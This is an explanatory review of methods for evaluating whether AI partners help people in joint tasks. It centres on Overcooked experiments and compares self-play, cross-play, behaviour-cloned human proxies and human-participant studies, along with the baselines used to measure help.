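# Evaluating whether an AI partner helps people in joint tasks: tests with human participants and self-play scores

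## Self-play, shared tasks and what counts as help

Research on human-AI cooperation studies joint tasks, in which a person and an AI act in the same environment towards a shared goal. Examples include cooking in a video game, building a house in Minecraft, writing software and working through a set of symptoms. Testing whether the AI helps the person requires volunteers, supervision and money, so researchers have relied heavily on a cheaper test. They pair the AI with a copy of itself and count the points the two copies earn.

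Self-play scores and tests with human participants often disagree. An AI that scores well with a copy of itself can get in a person's way, and game theory explains why. A human-AI team can also score well while one member does nearly all the work. Whether a good team score means the AI helped depends on what the researchers compare it with.

### Games with a shared payoff

The usual mathematical model of a joint task is a two-player game with a shared payoff. At each discrete time step, the environment is in some state (where the players stand, how many onions are in the pot), both players choose an action, the state changes in response, and both receive the same reward. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each available action for everything a player might have observed so far. A neural network or a few hundred lines of ordinary code can implement a policy. A person's way of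 playing also counts as a policy in this model, although people change how they play over time.

Any pairing of an AI policy with a human policy has an expected return, the total reward that the pair would earn on average over many rounds:

J(AI, human) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + … + γᵀ⁻¹R_T]

Here R₁, R₂ and so on are the shared rewards at each step, T is the number of steps in a round, and E is the average over everything random in the game and in the players' choices. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. When γ = 1, J is the average episode reward (the points a team earns in one round, also called the team score). *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), a study of AI building assistants in Minecraft, uses J to define a best response as an AI policy that maximizes J for a fixed human policy. Because a best response depends on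 the human policy, the ideal partner for a fast, experienced player may be a poor one for a beginner.

The self-play score is J(AI, AI), with a copy of the AI in the person's seat. The cross-play score is J(AI₁, AI₂), where AI₂ comes from a separate training run. Neither score involves a person. The two seats may differ, as in a kitchen with unequal halves, so the formal definition in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) averages over both seat assignments. Self-play is also the name of a training method in which an AI repeatedly plays with copies of itself and adjusts its policy towards whatever earned more reward.

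### Why self-play works in competition and fails in cooperation

By 2019, self-play and closely related methods had produced systems that did impressively against human experts at Go, Dota and StarCraft. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, asked why these systems still played well when they switched from AI opponents to human ones. They answered that the games were competitive, which two small game trees illustrate. In each tree, the AI moves left or right, then the person moves left or right, and the game ends.

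In the competitive tree, the AI wants a high payoff and the person wants to keep it low. The AI plans for a perfect opponent, who would respond to a move right by going left, leaving the AI with 3. That is still more than the AI would get by going left against such an opponent, so it goes right. The person then mistakenly goes right as well, and the AI gets 7.

In the shared tree, both players want a high payoff. The AI assumes its partner will play perfectly, in which case the left branch leads to 8, so it goes left. The person then goes left too, by mistake, and the payoff is 1. That is the lowest in the tree, so the AI could not have done worse by going right. The same kind of mistake helped the AI in the competitive game, but here it hurts both players, and the AI exposed them to it by assuming a perfect partner.

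The asymmetry is general. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, self-play that converges ends in an equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither player gains by departing alone. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, trace the success of self-play to a classical result: in such games every equilibrium policy is also a minimax policy, which secures some payoff v whatever the opponent does. So v is a floor. Now take a shared payoff, and suppose self-play has found the best pair of policies there is, with return J*. Then J(AI, partner) ≤ J* for every possible partner, simply because J* is the maximum, and nothing bounds the return from below. In cooperation the self-play score is a ceiling. (Real training often stops short of the optimum, so an AI can occasionally do better with a person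 than with its copy. It has no guarantee of doing even tolerably.)

Mixed teams of people and AIs had done well at Dota and Capture the Flag, an apparent counterexample, but Carroll and colleagues replied that the AI's individual ability may have accounted for those results. The reply is fair, and it also applies to tests with people: if one member's skill can be enough for a team to do well, a high score with a human partner doesn't prove coordination.

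### Conventions

Partners can fail to coordinate even when neither makes a mistake. Two people walking towards each other down a narrow corridor will pass if both step to their own right or both step to their own left, but if one goes right and the other left, they end up face to face. The two solutions are equally good, so the pair only needs to choose the same one. A habit of stepping to a particular side is a convention, which is arbitrary and lets partners coordinate only if both share it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Convention* (2007) uses driving on the right as its example.

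Pedestrians tend to follow a local convention when they pass each other in a corridor. *Crowd behaviour during high-stress evacuations in an immersive virtual environment* (Moussaïd, Kapadia and colleagues, 2016) reports that in an experiment in France, 81% of the people who met in a narrow corridor moved to the right. In the paper's own virtual corridor, with participants in Switzerland, more than 95% did. Pedestrians in Japan keep to the left, as the corridor measurements in *A Microscopic “Social Norm” Model to Obtain Realistic Macroscopic Velocity and Density Pedestrian Distributions* confirm, and they also pass each other without difficulty.

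Suppose a robot uses the corridor, a clean pass scores 1 and a blocked one 0, and people in this building step right 80% of the time. A robot that trains only with a copy of itself is equally likely to settle on right or left, and will earn a perfect self-play score of 1 either way. With people, the right-stepping robot will average 0.8 and the left-stepping robot 0.2, so the self-play score doesn't distinguish a decent partner from a dreadful one. Cross-play would at least reveal a problem, because robots from separate training runs would block each other half the time, as Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) point out about a similar case in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*.

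Self-play scores can rank two methods in the wrong order. Treutlein and colleagues discuss a game with ten levers, in which two players earn a reward only if both pull the same lever. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Self-play training settles on one of the nine, and the agent scores 1 with its copy. Two separately trained agents choose the same lever one time in nine, so their cross-play score is about 0.11. An agent that pulls the tenth lever because it is the only one that differs scores 0.9 with its copy and with anyone else who reasons the same way.

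Researchers use the term zero-shot coordination for the general problem of working with a partner never met in training, with no practice together. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu et al., 2020) introduced the problem and proposed shuffling interchangeable options during training so that an agent cannot come to depend on an arbitrary one. In the lever game, that leaves only the 0.9 lever to agree on. But Treutlein and colleagues later proved that in some games shuffling still leaves several incompatible policies, and choosing among them takes another arbitrary rule.

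Hu and colleagues also made cross-play the standard measurement, as a "cheap proxy" for a method's potential with human players. The reasoning is that if agents from separate runs of the same method cannot work together, they are unlikely to work with strangers. Chirra and colleagues call high cross-play between runs of the same method necessary but not sufficient. In the corridor example, a training method that always produced left-stepping robots would have perfect cross-play, but the robots would still block most of the people in the building.

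### The Overcooked kitchens

Much of the evidence comes from a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked* that Carroll and colleagues built in 2019 because they wanted a task where coordination is hard. Two cooks share a small grid of floor tiles and counters. At each timestep, a cook can move in one of four directions, stay put, or interact with the tile in front (pick something up, put it down, fill a pot). To make a soup, the cooks put three onions in a pot, let it cook for 20 timesteps, put the soup in a dish and take it to the serving counter. Each delivery earns the team 20 points. Onions and dishes are unlimited, but a cook can carry only one object at a time. A round in the original study lasted 400 timesteps.

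Of the five standard kitchens, only Forced Coordination requires teamwork, which matters for any claim about help. A counter separates the two cooks, with the onions and dishes on one side and the pots and serving area on the other, so neither can deliver a soup alone.

In the remaining four, one cook can do the whole job. Cramped Room is a small open space with a single pot, where the main difficulty is bumping into each other. Asymmetric Advantages gives each cook a separate, fully equipped area around two shared pots. One side is close to the serving counter and far from the onions, and the other side is the reverse. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, note that the cooks can work there independently but score more by dividing the labour. Coordination Ring is a tight loop with ingredients in one corner and pots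 in the opposite one, so the cooks have to move in the same direction, either clockwise or anticlockwise. Counter Circuit is a larger loop around a long central table. A cook can carry every onion the long way round, but it is quicker for one cook to put onions on the table and the other to pick them up from the far side.

Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) call this the difference between required and non-required cooperation in *Who is Helping Whom?*. They warn that when cooperation is not required, one player can finish the task while the other stands idle, and people may make up for a partner that does nothing useful. The team score still looks good in these cases.

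Some kitchens also expose the weakness of self-play more than others. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) trained ten agents separately in each kitchen by ordinary self-play, then paired each agent with a copy of itself and with the other nine.

| Kitchen | Can one cook do everything? | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | Yes | 259 | 257 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Yes | 278 | 278 |
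| Coordination Ring | Yes | 214 | 96 |
| Forced Coordination | No | 199 | 138 |
| Counter Circuit | Yes | 163 | 59 |

Gessler and colleagues found that the gaps in the last three rows came largely from agents reaching situations they had never seen, rather than from clashing conventions. They trained a second set of agents, still only with copies of themselves, but started the practice rounds from positions that had come up when different agents played together. Cross-play scores rose from 138 to 193 in Forced Coordination and from 59 to 140 in Counter Circuit. The same problem appeared when people played with the agents that Carroll and colleagues had put online. If a player left plates on several counters, an agent might stand in a corner, or repeatedly pick up an onion and put it down, even though it could have made more soup. A low cross-play score can therefore mean either that the partners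 have different ways of doing the task or that one of them is in a situation it never met in training.

Gessler and colleagues later built OvercookedV2, whose kitchens hide information such as the current recipe from some players, so that broad experience alone is not enough. In one kitchen, agents trained by ordinary self-play score 195 with a copy and 40 in cross-play. That gap has since nearly closed. In November 2026, Chirra and colleagues had language models write the cook's policy as a computer program and revise it using only self-play results. Programs by GPT-6 Astra scored 213 with a copy and 211 in cross-play in the same kitchen, and programs from different model families also worked together. Some gaps remain, mostly in a kitchen where partners have to form a convention during the round. The partners in all these Overcooked tests were other programs, so the results remove an old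 reason to expect failure with people but don't measure how well the programs work with them.

### Putting a model in the person's seat

A human proxy is a model of human behaviour that takes the person's place in the test, a middle option between pairing the AI with a copy of itself and pairing it with a real volunteer. The most common way to make one is behaviour cloning, a form of supervised learning. Researchers record people playing, then train a model to predict a person's next action from the state of the game. The finished model can play thousands of rounds overnight, and researchers use J(AI, proxy) as an estimate of J(AI, human).

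Researchers can also train an AI with a clone, but the AI will look good if the test uses the same one. To avoid this, Carroll and colleagues split their recordings in two, using one half to build a training partner and the other to build the proxy for the test. Both clones still come from the same game, website and sort of player, so the split gives only limited protection.

The clone is also limited by the recordings it learns from. *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024) reports that 58% of the actions in the small human dataset behind the Overcooked clones are "do nothing", which suggests that the game ran too fast for people to react. A model that always predicted "do nothing" would be right more than half the time. An ordinary clone also has a fixed policy, so it keeps colliding with the same partner in the same doorway, where a person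 would learn to wait. This biases the test against awkward partners that people would learn to work around, though it leaves out unrecorded human reactions that could hurt the AI's score, such as giving up.

### Help compared with what?

Suppose the researchers do recruit real people, and a person and an AI together average 120 points a round, or six soups. That score alone isn't evidence that the AI helped. Judging help requires comparing the score with what would have happened otherwise, and "otherwise" could mean at least two things.

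Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, give them names. Human augmentation means that the person and the AI together do better than the person alone. Human–AI synergy means that they do better than either of them alone, which is to say better than the better of the two. In the notation used above, with "idle" for a partner that does nothing:

augmentation = J(AI, human) − J(idle, human)

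synergy = J(AI, human) − the larger of J(idle, human) and J(AI, idle)

Suppose a person alone averages 60 points, the AI next to a partner who never moves averages 110, and the two together average 120. These figures are invented, but 60 is realistic: Carroll and colleagues estimated that one person could score roughly 180 points in about 1,200 timesteps of Counter Circuit, or 60 in a round of 400. The gain over the person alone is 120 − 60 = 60 points, so the team doubles the person's score. The gain over the better of the two alone is 120 − 110 = 10 points, or half a bowl of soup, since the AI would have made most of the soup anyway.

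A different AI might score only 20 points beside an idle partner but also reach 120 with the person. The gain over the person alone is again 60, and so is the gain over the better of the two alone, because neither could come close to 120 without the other. A study that reported only the team score and the human-alone baseline would not distinguish these two AIs.

The choice of baseline can change the conclusion about whether AI helps. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. The same experiments can therefore support the conclusion that AI helps people or that it would have been better to use just one of the two. The systems were older, and in more than 95% of them the AI offered input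 and a person made the final decision, which is very different from a task where both act together, such as cooking in a shared kitchen.

The right baseline for measuring the AI's help depends on the decision being made. If the AI could take over the job, the team should be compared with whichever of the two does better alone. If a person has to stay involved, for legal or safety reasons or because they want to do the work, the comparison should be between how well that person does with the AI and without it.

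Both baselines can be misleading. An AI that has never trained beside a motionless partner may get stuck behind one, which lowers J(AI, idle) and makes the synergy look larger than it is. In Forced Coordination, both baselines are zero because nobody can serve a soup alone, so every soup counts as a gain even if the AI was a barely adequate partner. Vaccaro and colleagues excluded such tasks from their analysis. For these tasks, the informative comparison is between the AI and another partner, human or artificial.

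Even a well-chosen subtraction compares only points, and a person may also care about effort and about how they do the job. If someone makes three soups alone, and the same three with half the walking when the AI helps, both formulas can give zero, although the person would call that help. This is why Laidlaw and colleagues counted their participants' actions in Minecraft as well as how much of the house got built. Someone who enjoys plating the soups may have a worse time if the AI always gets to the dishes first, even if the team scores higher. J uses the reward set by the game's designers, 20 points for each soup delivered, which is the same for every player.

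## The 2019 Overcooked experiment: cloned players and real players

Carroll and colleagues tested agents in their Overcooked kitchens with copies of themselves, with a human proxy, and with people. They predicted that agents trained only with other AIs would score well with their copies and badly with people, and that training with even a crude model of a person would help. The results supported both predictions, but less strongly with people than with the proxy. That discrepancy still matters because researchers still use the same kind of proxy. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, count more than 700 papers on zero-shot coordination in Overcooked and test their own agents with both a behaviour-cloned proxy and people.

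### Two clones from one set of recordings

Pairs of people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay, played each kitchen for about 1,200 timesteps. Carroll and colleagues discarded recordings that stopped early or had very low scores, which left 12 to 17 per kitchen. They set the cutoff at roughly what one person could earn alone, so the clones learned only from pairs who had worked together at least tolerably.

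For each kitchen, the researchers divided the recordings at random into two groups and trained a clone on each. The clones made their predictions from 64 numbers describing the situation, such as the distance to the nearest onion and whether a pot was ready. The clones sometimes got stuck, for example by repeatedly walking into each other, so the researchers added a rule that made a clone act at random after three timesteps in the same place.

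One clone was the agent's training partner, and the other was the proxy that stood in for a person in the test. If the agent learned to exploit a quirk of its training partner, such as turning left after dropping an onion, this would help in the test only if the proxy had the same quirk. The researchers trained five clones of each kind and picked a pair in which the proxy scored slightly higher than the training partner, because a clone usually plays a little worse than the people it imitates.

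Two copies of the same clone usually scored about as well as average people in the Cramped Room, Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring layouts, but they scored much worse in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit.

### The agents

The self-play agent was a neural network that practised only with a copy of itself.

In population-based training, several agents practise with one another. Carroll and colleagues used three. In each cycle, every possible pair played and learned together. The program then replaced the weakest agent with a copy of the strongest, and randomly raised or lowered some of the copy's training settings, such as its learning rate, by a quarter. Having several partners should make an agent less dependent on any one partner's habits, but agents that learn together can also settle on the same habits. Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) say in *Evaluating the Robustness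 of Collaborative Agents* that such populations tend to converge on overly specific solutions in cooperative games.

The joint planner used search rather than learning. It computed a nearly optimal plan for both cooks, and the agent carried out the first step of its own part. After the partner moved, the planner computed a new plan for both from the new position. It could therefore handle any arrangement of cooks and onions, but it always planned as if the partner would play its part perfectly from then on.

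The clone-trained agent used the same learning algorithm as the self-play agent, but trained with the practice clone as its partner. In most kitchens, an agent that started training with a competent clone never learned to play well, because it received the same reward for the clone's soups as for its own. The researchers solved this by starting with self-play and gradually replacing the agent's copy of itself with the clone. They didn't need to do this in Forced Coordination, where an idle agent earns nothing.

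Carroll and colleagues also tested the practice clone itself as an agent, and a planner that used the clone to predict its partner's moves.

Finally, they trained a "gold standard" agent with the proxy itself, the very partner it would meet in the test. Its score is an estimate of what a best response to the proxy could earn. Without that estimate, a sceptic could blame the self-play agent's poor results on the proxy's clumsy play. With it, the drop from the self-play score splits into two parts:

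J(self-play, self-play) − J(self-play, proxy) = [J(self-play, self-play) − J(gold, proxy)] + [J(gold, proxy) − J(self-play, proxy)]

The first bracket is roughly the number of points that even a well-prepared agent would lose by having a weaker partner. The second is the number of points that the self-play agent could have earned with this partner but didn't. The gold standard also shows how much the clone-trained agent lost by practising with a clone that differed from the proxy.

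### Results with the proxy

The self-play and population agents had scored very well with their own partners, but with the proxy they struggled to match even the practice clone, which only imitated people. They also scored well below the gold standard, so the proxy's weak play explains only part of the drop. The clone-trained agent outscored both and came closer to the gold standard.

The failures differed from kitchen to kitchen. In Asymmetric Advantages, where the two cooks work on either side of two shared pots, the self-play agent had learned to use only the top pot, but people use both. The agent would wait for its partner to serve the soup from the top pot while the partner was filling the bottom one. The clone-trained agent learned to use whichever pot suited the situation.

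In Asymmetric Advantages, the results also depended on which seat the agent took. In one seat, the clone-trained agent learned poorly and left most of the work to the clone. With the seats switched, a team that included the proxy outscored two copies of the self-play agent. Carroll and colleagues took this as a sign that the proxy was filling a role that is hard to learn by trial and error. A self-play score is a ceiling only when training has found the best pair of policies.

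In Coordination Ring, the self-play and population agents usually played as if all the traffic on a given stretch would go clockwise, or all of it anticlockwise. People went either way, so the two cooks met head-on and kept bumping into each other until the person gave way. When the clone-trained agent was carrying a plate for a finished soup, it took the shorter path even if someone was in the way, but when it was carrying onions, it tended to follow its partner's direction. The researchers saw similar behaviour with the proxy and with people, though they present these observations as speculation.

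The planners ran in only two kitchens because they needed so much computation. The joint planner scored higher with its copy than the learning agents did with theirs, but with the proxy it scored far below the gold standard. Much of the drop seems to have come from speed, since the planner planned for a partner who moved without delay, and human players are much slower. A planner that had the proxy's exact policy did much better. The planner that had the practice clone's policy instead did very badly. The agents in this part of the experiment always made the same choice in the same situation, so one wrong prediction could trap the pair in a loop for the rest of the round.

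### Results with 60 people

For the test with people, Carroll and colleagues recruited 60 participants aged 20 to 59 on Mechanical Turk. Each person played in all five kitchens with only one type of agent (self-play, population or clone-trained).

The type of agent made a clear difference to the score, F(2,224) = 6.49. The F statistic compares the variation between the three groups with the variation inside them, and a value at least this high would occur in about two of every thousand experiments if the agents were equally good. The 224 reflects the number of rounds rather than people. In follow-up comparisons, the clone-trained agent scored higher than both the self-play agent (p = .01) and the population agent (p < .01). It led in three kitchens and was about level with the better of the other two agents in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, where the clones were poor. In some kitchens,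 people did significantly better with it than pairs of people had done together.

The statistical test pooled all five kitchens, so it supports an overall advantage more strongly than a claim about any one kitchen. A conference reviewer of the draft by Carroll and colleagues pointed out that the error bars overlapped in all but two kitchens. Another reviewer was concerned that everyone in all three groups played the kitchens in the same order. This doesn't favour any agent, but it complicates comparisons between kitchens, because people had more practice by the time they reached the later ones.

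The result also depends on which rounds are counted. Many participants knew they were playing with an AI and seemed more interested in testing it, by watching it or getting in its way, than in making soup. Carroll and colleagues inspected the recordings and removed these rounds along with broken ones. The 41 removed rounds were spread fairly evenly across the three agents. When they put the uncooperative rounds back in, the clone-trained agent still beat the population agent, but its lead over the self-play agent narrowly missed significance (p = .06). The overall effect was also weaker (F(2,250) = 4.10). The paper reports p < .01 for this effect, but the correct value is about .018.

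Removing those rounds makes sense if the goal is to measure how well the agents help someone who is trying to cook. But people do experiment with unfamiliar machines, and an agent that performs badly when they do has a real weakness, which the smaller dataset doesn't measure.

### Why the gap was smaller with people

Carroll and colleagues guess that the agents' scores differed less with people than with the proxy because people learn. In Cramped Room, the self-play and population agents always delivered soup by the same route, even when someone was standing in it and another route was free. People noticed and stopped standing there, but the proxy could not learn to do so because its policy was fixed. Such learning helps most with an agent that has rigid habits, so it would have raised the scores of the self-play and population agents more than that of the clone-trained agent.

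People improve during these experiments. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, had 80 people play with a series of agents in random order, and scores rose as the session went on. Almost half of the participants called themselves novices at Overcooked. Because the agent changed from round to round, much of the improvement probably came from learning the game rather than a particular partner's habits.

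There are at least two other explanations for the smaller gap in 2019. First, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge, the practice clone was probably more like the proxy than like a real person, since both were made from the same recordings with the same method. The clone-trained agent would then have lost some of its advantage with people even if nobody had adapted. Second, the agents differed between the two tests. After the human study, the researchers found better training settings and reran only the simulations, so the published results compare newer agents playing with the proxy to older agents playing with people. The experiment can't show how much each of these factors contributed.

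If people did close part of the gap by adapting, the score does not measure the effort this took. Someone in Coordination Ring who backs up every time the agent comes round the corner may still deliver a respectable number of soups. Liang and colleagues warn that people can make a weak agent look better by doing the task themselves, so they also asked participants to rate each agent. One participant said an agent trained with a clone "was doing its own thing".

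### When a proxy is too generous

A proxy can also overstate how well an agent works with people, particularly if the agent practised with a similar clone, so Liang and colleagues decided not to use the proxy's scores to judge such agents. In their Counter Circuit results, an agent trained with a clone did about as well with a separate proxy as a newer agent that practised with a wide range of simulated partners. With people, the clone-trained agent averaged 54 points and the newer one 91. In a second, more complicated kitchen, the averages were 85 and 93, a difference that could easily have been chance.

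*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared recordings of the 2019 human players with rounds played by clones in Asymmetric Advantages, Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. It found that the clones did not cover the full range of what people did, and concluded that tests with clones cannot give a comprehensive comparison of training methods. *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* adds that clones trained on the small human dataset spend most of their time standing in one place. An agent can score well with such a partner by cooking alone, and these tests seldom show whether it can share a corridor.

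Clones also become less reliable as a round goes on. As Knott and colleagues explain, a clone behaves like a person only in situations like those in its recordings. A small mistake puts it in a slightly unfamiliar situation, where it is more likely to make another mistake, and the errors build up. An agent with strange habits will lead the clone into unfamiliar situations faster than a human partner would, so clones are least reliable as proxies for people when they are paired with agents that behave unlike people.

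*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) takes a more favourable view, citing the 2019 experiment as evidence that scores with the proxy correlate well with scores with people. The clone-trained agent did better overall in both tests. But the tests had only three types of agent in common, and two of those were trained without human data and failed in similar ways. The results reasonably support using a proxy to catch bad agents early, but they are weak evidence that it can be used to choose between two good ones.

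### Human behaviour or just more variety?

Carroll and colleagues raised another possible explanation for their main result. A clone acts more randomly than a trained self-play agent, so an agent that practises with a clone encounters more varied situations. The agent may have benefited only from this variety, not from the clone's resemblance to a person.

The researchers thought it unlikely that unfamiliar situations explained the learning agents' trouble, for two reasons. First, population-based training is supposed to make agents more robust, yet its agents had the same trouble as the self-play ones. Second, the planners can compute a sensible plan from any position, so no situation is unfamiliar to them, yet they showed the same broad pattern. The first reason is weak, because three agents that learn together may not provide much variety. The second is better, because the joint planner's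 losses must have come largely from its false assumption about its partner. This shows that a wrong model of the partner can by itself lower the score, but not that the learning agents had the same problem.

The results by kitchen offer some further support for the researchers' view. In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, where the clones were poor models of people, practising with them brought no clear advantage with real players. If only variety mattered, a poor clone might have helped nearly as much as a good one. However, those kitchens differ from the others in many ways besides clone quality, and a clone that seldom gets a soup made may not provide much useful variety.

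Knott and colleagues, a group that included three of the original researchers, later varied the situations directly. They started some agents' practice rounds from positions taken from recordings of people, then gave the agents small tests with an obvious right answer, such as picking up a soup left on a counter or taking over when the partner stops moving. The varied starts improved results on these tests but not scores with a separate set of simulated people, which in some cases fell. Because all the agents had practised with some kind of human model, the experiment shows what variety adds to such a model but not whether it could replace one. The group had first tried testing robustness with real players, but people varied so much that a clear answer would have required a huge number of them.

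More recent work favours the rival explanation. Gessler and colleagues found that varying the starting positions in training helped separately trained agents work together much better, without any human data, although they tested only AI partners. Carroll and colleagues had suggested training one agent across many kitchens to see whether self-play would then produce habits that people could work with. According to Zhang and colleagues, later research found that training in varied kitchens did help self-play agents work with people. The 2019 experiment is good evidence that practising with a clone beat the ordinary self-play and population training of the time, but it doesn't show that an agent must learn from human data to be a good partner.

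### Nobody cooked alone

The study with people had no human-alone baseline, although one person can do the whole job in four of the five kitchens. It compared three AI partners with one another and with human partners, so it can show that one agent was a better partner than another, but not that any of them was better than no partner.

The cutoffs that Carroll and colleagues used to discard weak recordings are the closest thing to a baseline. Scaled down to a round of 400 timesteps, like the 60 points for Counter Circuit, they are about 73 points in Cramped Room, 93 in Asymmetric Advantages and 50 in Coordination Ring. These are estimates, not measurements. There is even a cutoff for Forced Coordination, where a person playing alone would score nothing.

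A later study with 25 people, *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), did plot the average score of people playing alone next to the scores of human-AI teams. People averaged 3.25 with an expert human partner, included for comparison, and 2.08 with a self-play agent. The best agent in the study reached 3.68.

A human-alone score would still not show how much the person contributed to the team. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) describes an Overcooked study in which the AI could do most of the task by itself. Participants delivered a growing share of the dishes from round to round while team scores stayed flat, so the flat scores weren't good evidence that participants had learned nothing. They seemed to prefer serving soup to loading onions into pots, even though this made no visible difference to the score.

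## Varied training partners: do simulated tests rank agents as people do?

The 2019 experiment left open whether an agent has to learn from human data or just needs a wider range of partners. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, trained an agent with dozens of artificial partners and no recordings of people, and it worked better with people than an agent trained with a clone did. Other groups then looked for better ways to vary an agent's training partners. Several of them tested their agents both in simulation and with real participants, so their results can show whether simulated tests rank agents in the same order as tests with people.

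### Fictitious co-play

The method, fictitious co-play, starts with 32 self-play agents that train separately. They differ only in the random starting values of their networks, but that is enough to give them different habits, such as which way to step when they meet someone. The researchers save a copy of each agent at three points: before training, while it still acts more or less at random; when it earns half of its final reward; and at the end of training. This produces 96 partners of low, medium and high skill.

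A new agent then practises with random picks from this pool and learns to maximize its average score:

(1/96) × [J(agent, partner₁) + J(agent, partner₂) + … + J(agent, partner₉₆)]

Unlike in the population training of 2019, the partners no longer learn, so the agent has to do all the adapting.

With a human proxy, the co-play agent's teams delivered an average of 10.6 soups per 540-timestep round across the five kitchens. When the researchers left the two earlier copies of each partner out of the training pool, the average fell to 4.7 with the proxy, and from 8.6 to 1.0 with a partner that acted at random. Giving the training partners different network designs raised the proxy average from 4.7 to 7.0 when the earlier copies were left out, but added nothing when they were included. Differences in skill among the training partners therefore seem to have mattered most. When paired with the proxy,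 the co-play agent also outscored the clone-trained agent, although the clone-trained agent had practised with that sort of model.

Strouse and colleagues then recruited 114 people online. Each played 20 one-minute rounds with a random sequence of agents and kitchens, and after every two rounds rated which of the last two partners they preferred and how strongly. As with the proxy, the co-play agent scored highest (p < .001 against each rival), leaving out the earlier copies lowered its score sharply, and the clone-trained agent outscored the self-play agent.

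People preferred the clone-trained agent to the population agent (p = .003), although they delivered about as much soup with each and the difference was not significant. A test with a proxy could not have revealed this preference, however well the proxy imitated human play, because such a test produces only a score.

The recordings suggest why the co-play agent did well. In kitchens with two pots, it used both about equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one. It also moved more than the other agents in every kitchen except Forced Coordination, which suggests it got stuck behind people less often. One participant noticed that some partners stayed put "until I moved out of their way".

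### Other ways to vary the practice

*Maximum entropy* training rewards the practice partners themselves for being varied. *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2021) introduced MEP, an agent whose partners earn a bonus for making the population as a whole less predictable. Entropy is zero for a partner that always does the same thing in a given situation, and highest for one that chooses every action equally often. A population can have high entropy simply because all its members act at random, so Zhang and colleagues measured variety with a subtraction:

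variety = entropy of the partners' average policy − average entropy of the partners' own policies

If half the partners always go left and half always go right, the average policy is a coin toss but each partner is predictable, so variety is high. If every partner tosses a coin, the two terms cancel and variety is zero. Across the five kitchens, MEP's partners scored 0.34 on this measure and co-play partners 0.31. The partners that Zhang and colleagues trained for their own agent scored only 0.30, yet that agent did best with people. The agent had other advantages, but the result is a reason not to judge a set of partners by how much their individual moves differ.

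In *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, Li and colleagues built a population of agents gradually. Each new agent spent about three-quarters of its practice with earlier agents, mainly those that worked badly with the rest, and a quarter with a copy of itself. They named the resulting agent COLE.

Liang and colleagues generated partners with GAMMA, a method that uses recordings of artificial agents, people or both. One network compresses a recorded round into 16 numbers that describe how a player behaves, and another turns such numbers back into actions. Giving the second network a new set of 16 numbers produces a new partner, often a blend of players in the recordings.

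Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, added an adversary that searches through these generated partners for ones the agent handles badly. If the adversary only tried to lower the team score, it would pick useless partners, and in one experiment it did choose one that stood still in a corner. The researchers had it maximize regret instead:

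regret = J(partner, partner) − J(agent, partner)

A partner that stands still scores zero both with the agent and with a copy of itself, so its regret is zero. Regret is highest for partners that can do the task with a copy of themselves but not with this agent.

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, varied the kitchen rather than the partner. Their agent trained only with a copy of itself, but in random kitchens from a generator that can produce about 10¹⁷ of them. A habit such as always going clockwise round one table is of little use in the next kitchen. Agents trained in a single kitchen, including a co-play agent, scored zero when tested in 100 new ones. This fits the finding that most failures in Overcooked come from unfamiliar situations, which led Gessler and colleagues to call the game unsuitable as a benchmark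 for zero-shot coordination.

In 2026, Zhang and colleagues combined the two approaches. They trained a co-play pool and then trained one agent with that pool, both across many kitchens. The agent also had to predict the next state of the game, which requires some idea of what the partner is about to do.

### Agreement on the winner

The table compares the simulated and human results for these agents.

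| Study | New agent | Simulated test partners | People | Did the tests agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strouse and colleagues | Fictitious co-play | Proxy, self-play agents, random agents | 114 | Yes on the winner, and on clone-trained above self-play |
| Li and colleagues | COLE | Proxy, other trained agents | 130 | COLE won with the proxy in all five kitchens, but clearly with people in only three |
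| Liang and colleagues | GAMMA | Proxy | 80 | Mostly, but adding GAMMA to MEP clearly helped people in only one of two kitchens |
| Chaudhary and colleagues | Adversarially trained agent | Proxy | 40 | On the winner in one of two kitchens |
| Jha and colleagues | Cross-environment agent | Cross-play | 80 | No: another agent scored higher with people |
| Zhang and colleagues | Combined agent | Cross-play, proxy | 73 | Yes on the winner |

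The agent that did best in simulation usually did best with people too, at least in some kitchens. This result is useful but weaker than it looks, because each group was testing its own new method. Strouse and colleagues also used simulated results to decide which agents to try with people. This kind of filtering can reveal that an agent's simulated score was too high, but not that it was too low, because researchers never test the rejected agents with people. The last four studies in the table also come from overlapping teams at the University of Washington, so they are not fully independent.

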